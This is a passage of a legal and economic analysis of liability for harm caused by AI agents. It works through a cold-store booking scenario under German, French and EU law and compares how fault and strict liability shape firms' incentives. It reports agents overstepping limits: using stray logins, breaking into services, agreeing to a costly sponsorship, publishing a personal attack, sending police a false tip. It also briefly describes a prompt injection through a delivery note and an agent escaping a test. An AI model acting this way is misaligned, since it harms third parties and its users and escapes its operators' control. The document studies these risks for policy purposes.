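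The written instruction halves the number of intrusions. If it never causes one that would not otherwise have occurred, the probability that it would have prevented this intrusion is (60 − 30) / 60, or 50%. That would not convince a German judge. An Italian court asks whether causation is more likely than not, and 50% is exactly at that threshold. A French judge might award half the loss as a lost chance. The technical block avoids this difficulty because it stops the act whatever the agent tries. A sensible claimant will therefore focus more on permissions and blocks than on how the wholesaler worded its prompt.

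### When either of two agents could have done it

Suppose a fruit trader's agent had picked up the same login, both agents were using it that morning, and the cold store's records do not distinguish them. The importer can prove that one of the two firms ruined the fish, but not which.

Section 830 of the German Civil Code (BGB) covers cases where any of several people could have caused the harm and nobody can prove which of them did. In the textbook example, two hunters both fire carelessly and one bullet hits a walker. Each hunter is liable for the whole loss unless he proves that the bullet was not his. The claimant must show that each defendant's conduct could have caused the harm and that each would be liable if it had. The second requirement matters a great deal for agents. If the fruit trader was careless and the wholesaler was careful, the wholesaler may have caused the fish to spoil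 without being liable for it, so the importer recovers from neither.

German courts also do not apply section 830 where one party is already certain to be liable for the entire loss. Victims with a good claim against the wholesaler therefore cannot use the section to claim against the builder as well, even if the builder is richer.

French courts reached a similar result in cases about diethylstilbestrol, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Two companies had sold it, and by the time the daughters sued, few could prove which company's tablets their mothers had taken. In 2009 the Cour de cassation required each company to prove that its product was not responsible.

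### Collecting the whole sum from one defendant

Section 840 BGB makes people who are responsible for the same damage jointly liable. The worker may demand the full €60,000 from whichever is easiest to sue, but can collect it only once. French courts reach the same result by holding each liable for the whole (*in solidum*). If the builder goes bankrupt, the victims can still collect from the wholesaler, which then bears the risk of not recovering the builder's share.

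Each firm is jointly liable only for losses it would be liable for on its own. If a German wholesaler was careless and the builder's agent was defective, the two firms are jointly liable for the worker's €60,000 loss and the private person's €5,000 loss. The importer can claim its €200,000 loss only from the wholesaler, unless the builder was also at fault.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive's own rule of joint liability covers only the businesses that the directive makes liable, such as the builder and the model developer. The directive leaves recourse mostly to national law, with an exception for small software firms that does not extend to the large model developers. If a small firm supplied a defective component, the manufacturer that built it into a product is bound by any contract in which it waived recourse against that firm.

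### The €665,000 from one firm to the next

French law best illustrates the whole chain of claims, because even a careful wholesaler may owe the full amount as custodian. If the court accepts that software is a thing, finds that the wholesaler had custody of it, and treats all of the caterer's lost orders as certain and direct losses, the wholesaler pays the four victims €665,000 and then tries to recover it from the builder and the model developer.

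It can ask each of them only for that firm's share. French courts set the shares according to the seriousness of each party's fault, or equally if nobody was at fault. A custodian who did nothing wrong can normally pass the whole sum on to those who did. Three outcomes are possible among many:

| | Builder and developer both at fault | Defective agent, but no proven fault | Defective agent, and a €30,000 cap in the builder's contract |
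|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler pays the victims | €665,000 | €665,000 | €665,000 |
| Wholesaler recovers from the builder | €399,000 | €132,500 | €30,000 |
| Wholesaler recovers from the model developer | €266,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wholesaler finally bears | Nothing | €532,500 | €635,000 |

In the case in the left-hand column, the builder had seen three earlier intrusions but had not added a block, while the developer knew its model used stray logins and did not warn the firms building on it. The court divides the blame 60 to 40. Because all the claims are based on fault, they cover all four losses.

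In the middle column, the wholesaler can prove only that the agent was defective. If France keeps its extension to business property, product liability covers €265,000, and two parties without fault split that amount equally. The model worked well in other agents, so the court does not find it defective and its developer pays nothing.

The wholesaler cannot recover the caterer's €400,000 from the builder, because custody makes the wholesaler liable for every kind of loss, while a defect makes the builder liable only for some kinds. Without the French extension, the wholesaler could not recover the loss of the importer's fish either, and would get back only €32,500.

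Evidence is a second weak point. The victims could win against a custodian without proving a defect, so the wholesaler has to prove one from scratch, against a firm that holds most of the logs. The directive allows someone who has taken over a victim's rights to sue in the victim's place, so the wholesaler can probably ask for disclosure, but only for the losses that the directive covers. A French defendant can bring the builder into the original lawsuit, and a German one can serve a formal notice that binds the builder to the first court's findings. Either is better than waiting, because a later court might disagree about what happened.

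In Germany, a careful wholesaler owes nothing and so has nothing to pass on. A careless wholesaler pays €265,000, and if the builder is liable only for a defect, the wholesaler can seek a contribution from it toward only €65,000. The court would weigh what each side contributed to the harm, so a wholesaler that had ignored a telephone warning would probably recover little.

### How contracts move the loss

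Firms can agree to different shares by contract. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* notes that AI providers may refuse risks they cannot quantify, since they don't know how customers will deploy their systems, and suggests dividing liability by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who owes what. This works reasonably well between firms with equal bargaining power. But Interface observes that companies further down the chain often bear an unfair share of the burden because they have less power in negotiations. A food wholesaler, for example, accepts a model developer's standard terms without negotiating.

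Suppliers usually limit their liability with a cap. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for individuals outside Europe limited its total liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. An indemnity goes further, because the customer promises to reimburse the supplier for claims by outsiders. If the wholesaler had signed one, the worker could win €60,000 from the builder for a defective agent, and the builder could recover that sum from the wholesaler, even if the wholesaler had done nothing wrong. Under German law, nobody can exclude liability in advance for their own intentional wrongdoing, and standard terms generally cannot exclude liability for gross negligence.

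On JPMorgan Chase's earnings call of 13 October 2026, executives said customers could face liability if an agent using their login took an unwanted action, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). ActuIA gives the same warning without qualification. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said the next day it would limit agents' access while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that agents authorise.

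By November, banks had written this position into their customer terms. Citi's new online terms treat everything that an outside agent does with a customer's permission to access the account as the customer's own act, even if somebody has hacked the agent. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) lists JPMorgan and PNC among the banks that had already changed their terms. Wells Fargo followed on 24 November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

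A European bank could not copy these terms unchanged for consumers. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, banks must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorise, and the customer bears at most €50 unless there was fraud or gross negligence. The parties would dispute whether giving an agent a login authorises everything it then does, or is grossly negligent. The German broker Scalable Capital avoided much of this problem when it opened its platform to AI assistants in August, by requiring users to approve each trade and preventing the assistants from withdrawing money (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*).

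None of these terms binds an outsider. The worker never agreed to the builder's cap, and the directive would not let the builder use it against an injured person anyway. A bank can require its customer to bear an agent's losses, but if the agent also damages a stranger's property, that contract does not change the stranger's claim. Contracts can still hurt victims indirectly, by leaving the final loss with a firm that cannot pay. Joint liability reduces that danger when a second, richer firm is also liable.

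### A private person with a capable agent

Now suppose the wholesaler's agent was not involved. The private person who rented space for the family wedding tells an agent at home to make sure the food goes in first. The agent finds the login and rearranges the queue, causing the same injury and spoiling the same fish. The loss to other people is €660,000.

Many of the rules for businesses, including the AI Act's duties and Czech section 2924, do not apply to a private person who runs an agent. Someone who assembles the agent at home, outside any commercial activity, is not liable as its manufacturer either. If they used a free model published by volunteers, there may be no manufacturer to sue. A German victim would have to prove that the private person was careless. French custody liability makes no exception for households, so a French court that accepted software as a thing could hold a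 family liable for €660,000.

The care required depends on what the person did. A subscriber who leaves a popular assistant's settings alone can hardly know how it treats passwords it comes across. A hobbyist who removes the safeguards and lets it run overnight is much harder to defend. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which an autonomous coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator had reportedly let it write blog posts and did not read this one before it appeared. A German court would probably find that the post violated the maintainer's personality rights, which section 823(1) BGB protects, and that the operator had fairly plainly failed to supervise the agent.

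Often the user bears the loss. In another of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and woke up to find it had agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

Interface proposes sorting agents into five levels of autonomy and moving liability towards developers as the user's control shrinks, much as British law protects the occupant of a self-driving car. This is attractive for the subscriber who keeps the default settings, but it fits the hobbyist badly, because an owner who switches off every approval step has chosen the high level of autonomy and should not be protected from liability for it.

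### Two agents that are harmless apart

In the last variant, the wholesaler and a supermarket each run an agent with proper access to the cold store's bookings, and nobody uses a stolen login. The wholesaler's agent tries to avoid waiting, and the supermarket's tries to avoid late fees. Each reacts to the other's changes, and after 900 changes in twenty minutes the schedule on the dock no longer matches the bookings. Either agent alone would have stopped after a handful of changes.

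Causation is easier here than it looks. Without the wholesaler's agent there would have been no loop, and without the supermarket's there would have been none either, so both pass the but-for test. Lawyers distinguish this from two similar situations:

| What happened | But-for test | Treatment in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| One of two agents did it, and nobody knows which | Gives no answer | Both liable under section 830, if each would be liable as the cause |
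| Both did it, and either would have been enough | Fails for both | Courts treat both as causes anyway |
| Both did it, and neither would have been enough | Passes for both | Both are causes |

Liability is hard to establish because each agent did only what a careful clerk would have done. The victims' best argument in Germany is that each firm should have limited how many changes its agent could make in an hour. If either limit would have stopped the loop, each omission caused the whole accident. If a court thinks nobody could have been expected to set a limit, the victims have no fault claim.

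Under French custody liability, each firm would be liable to the victims for the full €665,000, and the two firms would then split the loss at €332,500 each. The builders might be liable under product liability law, since anyone who sells an agent for shared booking systems should expect it to interact with other agents there.

Proving the loop would require both firms' logs, because each firm's logs record one half of the exchange. Beckers and Teubner's compensation fund may make sense for a market crash involving thousands of agents, but it seems unnecessary where the victims can name two firms and obtain their logs.

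## The European Union's attempts to write an operator regime

The loop between the two agents could cost the wholesaler €332,500 in France and nothing in Germany, because EU law leaves operator liability to each country. An expert group in 2019, the European Parliament in 2020 and the European Commission in 2022 each proposed common rules that might have narrowed such differences, but none became law. After the incidents of summer 2026, several members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the Commission to try again.

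### The 2019 expert group

The first design for an operator regime appeared in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The Commission had set up the group, but its members were independent. They found that national law gave victims at least basic protection, but that some would struggle to get compensation because AI systems are complex and hard to predict and can change after sale.

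The group recommended strict liability for technology that operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. The operator would be liable, but a system can have two operators. The frontend operator mainly decides on the system's use, as the wholesaler does in the cold-store case. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support, as the agent builder does when it hosts and updates the agent. Whichever operator had more control over the risk would be strictly liable.

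The injured worker would have had to work out whether the wholesaler or the builder had more control before knowing whom to sue. That question might not even have arisen, since scheduling software doesn't typically cause significant harm.

Another recommendation, which suits the case better, is that a firm using an autonomous system as it would use an employee should be liable for the system as it would be for the employee. Each country would then treat employees and software alike, but a careful wholesaler would still be liable in France and not in Germany.

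The experts would hold an autonomous system to the standard for human helpers until it outperforms them, and then to that of comparable technology available to the operator. This works for driving, where one can count accidents. But an agent may be much better than a human dispatcher at filling lorries and also more likely to use other people's passwords without permission, so a court would have to decide which aspect of performance to compare.

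The group also wanted producers to build in logging where appropriate. If the logs were missing, the court would presume whatever the victim needed them to prove. An operator that had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from a producer that had failed to provide logging. The group would also have denied producers the development-risk defence, but the EU kept it in 2024.

### The Parliament's two-tier draft

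The European Parliament can ask for a law, but generally only the Commission can propose one. In 2020 the Parliament asked for a regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state, and supplied a complete text. It had first published a draft by Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP (European Parliament, 2020). Voss saw a gap in the law on claims against firms that use AI, because victims often have no contract with the firm and can't prove it was at fault. The draft compared such a firm to the owner of a car or a pet, who controls something that can endanger the public unpredictably.

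The European Parliament adopted the final version, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, in October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Its definition of an autonomous system describes today's agents surprisingly well. Such a system has a goal and predetermined instructions, but can act "without being limited to such instructions".

An annex was to list all high-risk systems, and their operators would be strictly liable. Force majeure would be the operators' only defence, so they could not avoid liability by showing that they had acted carefully or that the system had acted autonomously. They would also need liability insurance.

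Operators of all other systems would be liable for fault, which the court would presume. To avoid liability, an operator would normally have to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. It could not simply argue that the AI had acted by itself. California has barred a similar argument since January 2026.

The Parliament used the expert group's two kinds of operator but made them jointly liable, so the worker could sue either. The operators would then divide the damages according to their control over the risk. If a court put the builder's control at 60% and the wholesaler's at 40%, they would bear €159,000 and €106,000 of a €265,000 award.

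However, the draft applied product liability law, instead of its own rules, to backend operators who were also producers. In 2020 that exception looked narrow because lawyers still disagreed about whether software was a product. The 2024 Product Liability Directive settled that it is, so the exception would now probably cover most agent builders and leave the wholesaler as the only operator.

The draft covered injuries and damage to property, including company property. It also covered "significant immaterial harm" that results in a verifiable economic loss, but its explanation of this phrase requires that the victim's personal interests be impaired. A caterer that has lost orders would have trouble meeting that requirement.

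Voss had proposed maximum totals of €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage from one operation, the same amounts that German road traffic law sets for automated driving. The final text changed the limits to €2 million per injured person and €1 million per person for property or economic loss. But it kept a rule from his draft that reduces everyone's compensation if the combined claims exceed the "maximum total amounts". If an accident injured ten workers and each lost €1 million, they might receive €10 million in total or only €2 million, depending on which provision a court followed.

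The treatment of outside interference was also odd. The operator of an unlisted system would have to pay for harm caused by a third party's interference if that party was untraceable or had no money. Read literally, this applies even to an operator that took every precaution. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a delivery note that makes the wholesaler's agent break into the booking system. A careful wholesaler would owe compensation if nobody could trace the stranger, but would owe nothing if the agent broke in without outside interference.

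### The Commission's 2022 proposal

The Parliament had asked for strict liability. Two years later, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) instead kept fault liability and made parts of it easier to prove. The Commission postponed the question of strict liability for operators to a review planned for five years after the directive took effect. It proposed the new product liability rules on the same day as the directive.

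The first tool was disclosure, which let a victim with a plausible claim ask a court to order a firm to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system. Under the European Commission's text, if the firm disobeyed, the court would presume what the evidence was meant to prove, that the firm had breached its duty of care. The firm could rebut this presumption.

The second was a presumption about causation. Under the first condition, as set out in *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022), the victim had to prove the defendant's fault, unless the court had already presumed it because of missing evidence, and the breached duty had to be directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault influenced what the AI system did, and the victim had to prove that the system's act led to the damage. If the system was not high-risk, the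 presumption applied only where the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

The presumption therefore linked the firm's carelessness to the AI's act, but not the AI's act to the injury. It would still have helped some claimants. In the rerun example, a written instruction to stay out of other firms' systems had a 50% chance of preventing the accident, which is too low for a German judge. If the wholesaler had carelessly left the instruction out and the presumption applied, the wholesaler would have to prove that the agent would have used the login anyway. A 50% chance would not prove this, so the worker and the two owners of the food would receive €265,000 instead of nothing.

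Private users had more protection, because the presumption applied to them only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. It would therefore apply to a hobbyist who removed an assistant's safeguards, but not to a subscriber who left the assistant on its default settings.

### The cold-store accident under both designs

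The next table shows what the wholesaler would owe in Germany under each design. It leaves out the caterer's €400,000, which would be doubtful under the 2020 draft and generally not recoverable under the 2022 proposal. The middle column assumes that the victims can prove what the agent did, but that the evidence doesn't show whether the wholesaler was careful.

| Design | Wholesaler was careless | Evidence is unclear | Wholesaler was careful |
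|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft, agent on the high-risk list | €265,000 | €265,000 | €265,000 |
| 2020 draft, agent not on the list | €265,000 | €265,000 | Nothing |
| 2022 proposal | €265,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

The second row is the most realistic outcome of the 2020 draft, because Voss's original list contains nothing like a scheduling agent. Presumed fault would still have helped the worker, because the wholesaler would have had to explain its permissions and alerts.

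Under the 2022 proposal, the worker would first have had to prove carelessness, which is the hardest part of the case. The proposal offered little help with this outside the high-risk category, and a food-scheduling agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the disclosure rules probably would not have applied.

In France, the 2020 draft might have left some victims worse off. It would have prevailed over conflicting national rules on strict liability for AI. If those rules included French liability for things in one's custody, someone with €3 million in injuries from a listed system could have recovered only €2 million, although French law sets no such limit. For unlisted systems, the draft would have left stricter national laws in force.

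### How the directive died

MEPs suspended work on the AI Liability Directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In 2024, Commission staff prepared an updated text, the Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), to match the Act's final wording. That September, a study for the Parliament suggested extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually replacing it with a regulation on software liability, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

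Voss, who was again in charge of the file, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a final vote in early 2026. But in February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. It did so formally on 6 October.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports the Commission's stated reason, that governments were unlikely to agree. Commissioner Jozef Síkela repeated this in October 2026, telling the Parliament that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", where the member states' governments meet, and no agreement between the Council and the Parliament. This doesn't fully explain the withdrawal, because the Commission gave up before negotiations had started. The Parliament had not yet adopted a position, the Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which chaired the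 Council in early 2025, had wanted to continue. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law at the time to make Europe more competitive.

Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that supporters of the directive blamed its withdrawal on pressure from technology companies for simpler rules. The business case against the directive was that it added another layer to the AI Act and the new product liability rules. In ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, the commentator van der Putten called the withdrawal sensible tidying-up and predicted that many of the lawsuits it prevented would have failed anyway. That prediction is plausible because the directive left victims to prove fault, but it supports strengthening the directive more than it supports withdrawing it.

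In 2022 BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer groups, objected that consumers would still have to prove a company's fault, which they could hardly do with an opaque AI system. The proposal had few enthusiastic defenders, because many who wanted a liability law thought it too weak and those who did not want one thought it unnecessary.

MEPs were divided too, and not simply between left and right. Voss wanted a harmonised law because companies currently face 27 different ones (Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*), and he warned of a "Wild West" after the withdrawal was announced. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, made a similar argument about business in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, writing that the withdrawal would increase fragmentation. Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei asked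 the Commission to include an updated version of the directive in its next package of digital reforms (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

Voss's own group, the centre-right EPP, opposed the proposal, as did the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots. On 20 May 2025 the Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected it by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). Five years earlier the Parliament had voted almost unanimously for much stricter rules, although that vote was only a request and the 2024 elections had since changed its membership.

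The Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court. The EU's Court of Justice had confirmed in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal but must be able to justify doing so. On 3 December 2025 an overwhelming majority of the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to sue. The centre-right opposed a lawsuit, and progressive MEPs did not press for one because they wanted to avoid harming another case, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

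The Council and Parliament had meanwhile agreed on new rules for manufacturers. That was easier because the EU had regulated product liability since 1985, so governments were revising rules they already shared. A common rule for operators would have affected the general rules of each country's tort law. Even presumed fault, the milder half of the 2020 draft, would have changed German law considerably, and strict liability for AI would have added to Germany's list of strict liabilities, which its legislators have always controlled themselves.

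### Bertolini's single operator

Bertolini's study for the Legal Affairs Committee appeared in July 2025, between the announcement and the formal withdrawal. It sets out four options. The EU could withdraw the directive, keep it as it was, turn it into a clear fault rule for high-risk AI, or replace it with strict liability for high-risk AI. Bertolini prefers strict liability, ideally in a regulation, and regards the clear fault rule as an acceptable second best.

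Bertolini considers keeping the directive unchanged even worse than withdrawing it. Victims would have to prove a good deal before the presumption helped them, and national courts would interpret the rules differently or turn to more familiar ones. The EU would have the same patchwork of national rules, plus a law that made it harder to pass a better one. This may be too pessimistic, because the presumption could decide cases like the one with the missing instruction, but those cases would be rare if victims could seldom prove fault.

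The study also finds the 2024 Product Liability Directive insufficient by itself, because it still makes liability depend on a lack of safety. An AI system can cause harm despite careful design and investment in safety, much as in the careful version of the cold-store accident, and Bertolini thinks the victim should not bear that loss either.

Under Bertolini's preferred rule, the victim would sue one operator, which would insure the risk, pay the victim and recover what it could from other firms. The victim would not need disclosure or presumptions about fault, because fault would not matter. Bertolini thinks that making several operators jointly liable would not adequately resolve uncertainty about causes, since the parties would still have to work out who did what.

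A single defendant helps victims only if they can identify it. Bertolini takes the definition of operator from the Parliament's 2020 draft, but suggests that the law could instead refer to both the provider and the deployer under the AI Act. In the cold-store case, those are the agent builder and the wholesaler, so a legislator would still have to choose between them or make both liable. Choosing the wholesaler would give the worker an easy claim, but perhaps against a small business that cannot change how the agent behaves. If the builder were liable instead, the worker would have to find out which company's software moved the bookings.

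Bertolini's strict rule would also apply only to high-risk systems. If "high-risk" meant the AI Act's categories, the wholesaler's agent would probably fall outside them, and the four victims would again have to rely on national law.

### The renewed dispute of autumn 2026

Within a year of the committee's decision not to sue, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and several other services. *S&Ds on AI governance* (S&D Group, 2026), a statement by the Parliament's Socialists, opens with another case, an OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian government's Medicare data portal in June. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that neither action achieved much, but that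 Anthropic told the governments only months later.

The Commission first responded by using existing law. Its AI Office gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, and the Commission soon sent questions to developers. In the October podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the host notes that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, at a summit in Dublin that week, had repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient to address the risks of autonomous agents.

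On 22 October the Parliament debated global AI rules in Strasbourg, with much of the discussion about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak went further and asked for a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Van Sparrentak argued that everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if a phone charger explodes in somebody's home.

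If an AI agent set fire to somebody's home, EU law would already treat it much like the charger, provided the agent was defective and came onto the market after the new rules took effect. The gap is in cases unlike the charger's, such as spoiled business stock or a laboratory accident before anything is for sale. Van Sparrentak's demand to cover testing and development addresses the laboratory case.

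The Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari replied for the centre-right that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and that Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet. Kokalari also argues that Europe can shape global rules only if it leads in developing AI, while its developers are currently behind American and Chinese competitors (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). There is a reasonable case for waiting, because the new product liability rules had not begun to apply in October and so nobody knew how well they would work.

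The claim that the AI Act is enough is weaker. As Benifei pointed out, a fine can punish a company without compensating anybody, so the injured worker would still be €60,000 short. The Act also largely excludes testing and development before a system reaches the market. Parts of it do not yet apply, partly because of amendments that Kokalari helped lead through the Parliament.

Voss again departed from the centre-right's line by proposing international inspections, with compulsory testing, incident reporting and liability requirements. Support for liability was growing outside Europe as well. In the United States, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* for using the American doctrine on exceptionally dangerous activities, which resembles Europe's strict liability for dangerous operations. At a Senate hearing in September, the Republican Josh Hawley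 put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc takes this from a Politico report that presents it as a parallel to the Greens' idea, but the two overlap only partly. Altman's framework depends on what a company's model can do, so it could cover a dangerous model during testing. But it might not cover a company like the wholesaler, because the worker at the loading bay was hurt by an ordinary booking change, which an agent with a password can make without much hacking skill.

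On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in public institutions by 405 votes to 133. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) describes calls for human oversight of political decisions and for an international agreement. The vote did not start a legislative procedure on liability, and the Commission had not announced a new proposal by early December.

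### What a new act would have to change

Reviving the old texts would leave most of the problem unsolved. The 2022 proposal would require OpenAI's victims to prove fault, although the warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion would help them do so. The 2020 draft is better suited to such cases because it applied to anyone operating an AI system, whether or not the system was for sale. If an agent escaped from a test and damaged property in the EU, its developer would be the operator and would have to prove that it had monitored the agent properly. It is less certain that the draft covered Hugging Face's main losses, because staff time and replaced credentials are not injuries and may not count as property damage.

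The strict-liability provisions of the 2020 draft have held up least well. Voss's list of what they covered contained drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines that clean public places. The Parliament left the list blank in the text it adopted, so it voted for strict liability without deciding which technologies would be subject to it. It said at the time that such technology was "still very rare" and that the discussion was mostly about the future.

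The listed machines each had one job, from which a legislator could guess how much harm they might do. A general-purpose agent can both schedule lorries and repair a hospital's servers. Listing the agent would burden every dentist who uses it to book appointments, but listing only the hospital work would miss a scheduling agent that finds somebody else's password.

A list also takes time to change. Under the 2020 draft, the Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months, and any addition would have taken effect six months after adoption. A new type of agent that appeared just after a review could have gone about a year without strict liability, and frontier models now change several times a year.

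In its resolution, the Parliament asked for strict liability for any unlisted system that caused repeated incidents with serious harm. If the Commission later listed the system, the listing would apply from the first proven incident. But the Parliament did not include this rule in the articles of its draft. The rule would suit agents better than a fixed list, though lawyers would still argue about whether two agents built on the same model, or one agent before and after an update, are the same system.

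## Which rule makes firms pay for misalignment

The drafters of a new act would have to choose which firm pays and under what rule. The choice affects safety as well as compensation, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when that reason is strong enough.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, judged liability rules by the benefits people get from their activities minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. This measure leaves out lawyers' fees and whether it is fair for a particular person to bear a loss. The omission is serious for the injured worker at the loading bay, but it makes each rule's effect on firms easier to see.

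### When a precaution is worth its cost

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes x for what a firm spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h for the harm. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. An extra euro of care is worthwhile as long as it lowers the expected harm, p(x)h, by more than a euro. Beyond that point, further care costs more than the harm it prevents, so some risk remains even at the best level of care.

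Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its care and the harm, so the cheapest choice for the firm is also the cheapest for society. Fault liability can produce the same level of care. If a court sets the standard at that level, a firm that takes less care risks paying for the whole loss, and one that takes more gains nothing. But besides measuring the harm, which is all it must do under strict liability, the court must work out how much care was worth taking and how much the firm took.

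Some harm remains even when everyone is careful. Victims bear it under fault liability, while the firm bears it under strict liability. Shavell's 1980 article uses taxis as an example. If careful drivers don't have to pay for injuring pedestrians, fares don't include that cost, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and demand falls. Strict liability therefore affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it.

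### An invented scheduling task

The figures in this example are invented. Each time a wholesaler gives its agent a scheduling task, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing outsiders a €100,000 loss, so the expected loss is €10 per task. Oversight, meaning tight permissions and somebody who responds to alerts, costs €4 per task and cuts the expected loss by €8, to €2, so it is worth buying.

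Under a perfectly enforced fault rule, the wholesaler buys the oversight and owes nothing for the remaining €2 of harm, so it pays €4 in total. Under strict liability, it also buys the oversight but pays €6 because it must cover that harm. This difference affects which tasks it gives the agent. The wholesaler would profit from a task that earns it €5 under the fault rule, even though the task costs it and the victims €6 in total, but would not run that task under strict liability.

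Both results assume that the wholesaler pays for every loss it is liable for. In practice, some victims never learn that an agent was involved, some cannot prove it, and some suffer a kind of loss that the law excludes. If victims recover only 20% of their losses, oversight costs the wholesaler €4 but lowers its expected payments by only €1.60, from €2 to €0.40. The wholesaler therefore doesn't buy oversight, even under strict liability.

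| Rule | Share of losses recovered | Wholesaler's cost without oversight | Cost with oversight | Does it buy oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 100% | €10 | €4 | Yes |
| Strict | 100% | €10 | €6 | Yes |
| Fault | 45% | €4.50 | €4 | Yes |
| Strict | 45% | €4.50 | €4.90 | No |
| Fault | 20% | €2 | €4 | No |
| Strict | 20% | €2 | €4.40 | No |

Surprisingly, the fault rule works better than the strict one in the 45% rows. Buying oversight frees the wholesaler from all liability under the fault rule, which is worth €4.50, whereas under strict liability it still has to pay for some of the remaining accidents. The fault rule has this advantage only if the court can tell whether the oversight was good enough.

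In this example, strict liability makes oversight worth paying for if victims recover at least half of their losses. In the cold-store case, a German rule limited to injury and property damage would cover €265,000 of the €665,000 in losses, or about 40%. If all the agent's accidents had the same mix of losses, oversight would save the wholesaler about €3.19 per task, which is less than it costs. Excluding the caterer's €400,000 loss can therefore also remove the wholesaler's reason to take a precaution that would have protected the worker.

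### The developer's training fix

Even with oversight, the expected loss is €2 per task, partly because the agent tends to go around obstacles. The wholesaler can't change that tendency. For simplicity, we treat the agent builder and the model developer as one firm, the developer. For €1 per task, the developer could improve the agent's training and cut the expected loss from €2 to €0.50. We assume for now that better training prevents only accidents that oversight would miss, so it is worth €1.50 per task whatever the wholesaler does. With both oversight and better training, the cost of precautions plus expected harm is €5.50 per task, the lowest total available.

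Suppose victims can sue the developer but win only 40% of the time. The fix then lowers the developer's expected payments from €0.80 to €0.20. This saves the developer €0.60, but the fix costs €1, so the developer leaves the training as it is. It would pay for the fix only if victims won more than two thirds of their cases.

Making both firms strictly liable and dividing each loss between them does not give both enough reason to act. The wholesaler must bear at least half of every loss for oversight to be worth its cost, and the developer must bear at least two thirds for the fix to be worth its cost. These shares add up to about 117%, so no fixed division of a single compensation payment can provide both.

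Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, find the same problem more generally. When two firms split the damages and can vary how much care they take, both take too little. This is true whether one firm's care can replace the other's or each firm's care is useless without the other's, as when a self-driving car needs both good sensors and good software. Making each firm pay the full loss would restore the incentive, but the victim would be paid twice. Courts in continental Europe generally award only compensation, so in practice any additional payment would have to be a fine.

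### What prices, contracts and recourse can repair

A strictly liable wholesaler has a reason to care about the developer's training because it bears the remaining €2. It would pay up to €1.50 more per task for an agent with the fix. The developer could charge €1.25 more, spend €1 of that on the fix and keep the rest, so the fix would happen without anyone suing the developer.

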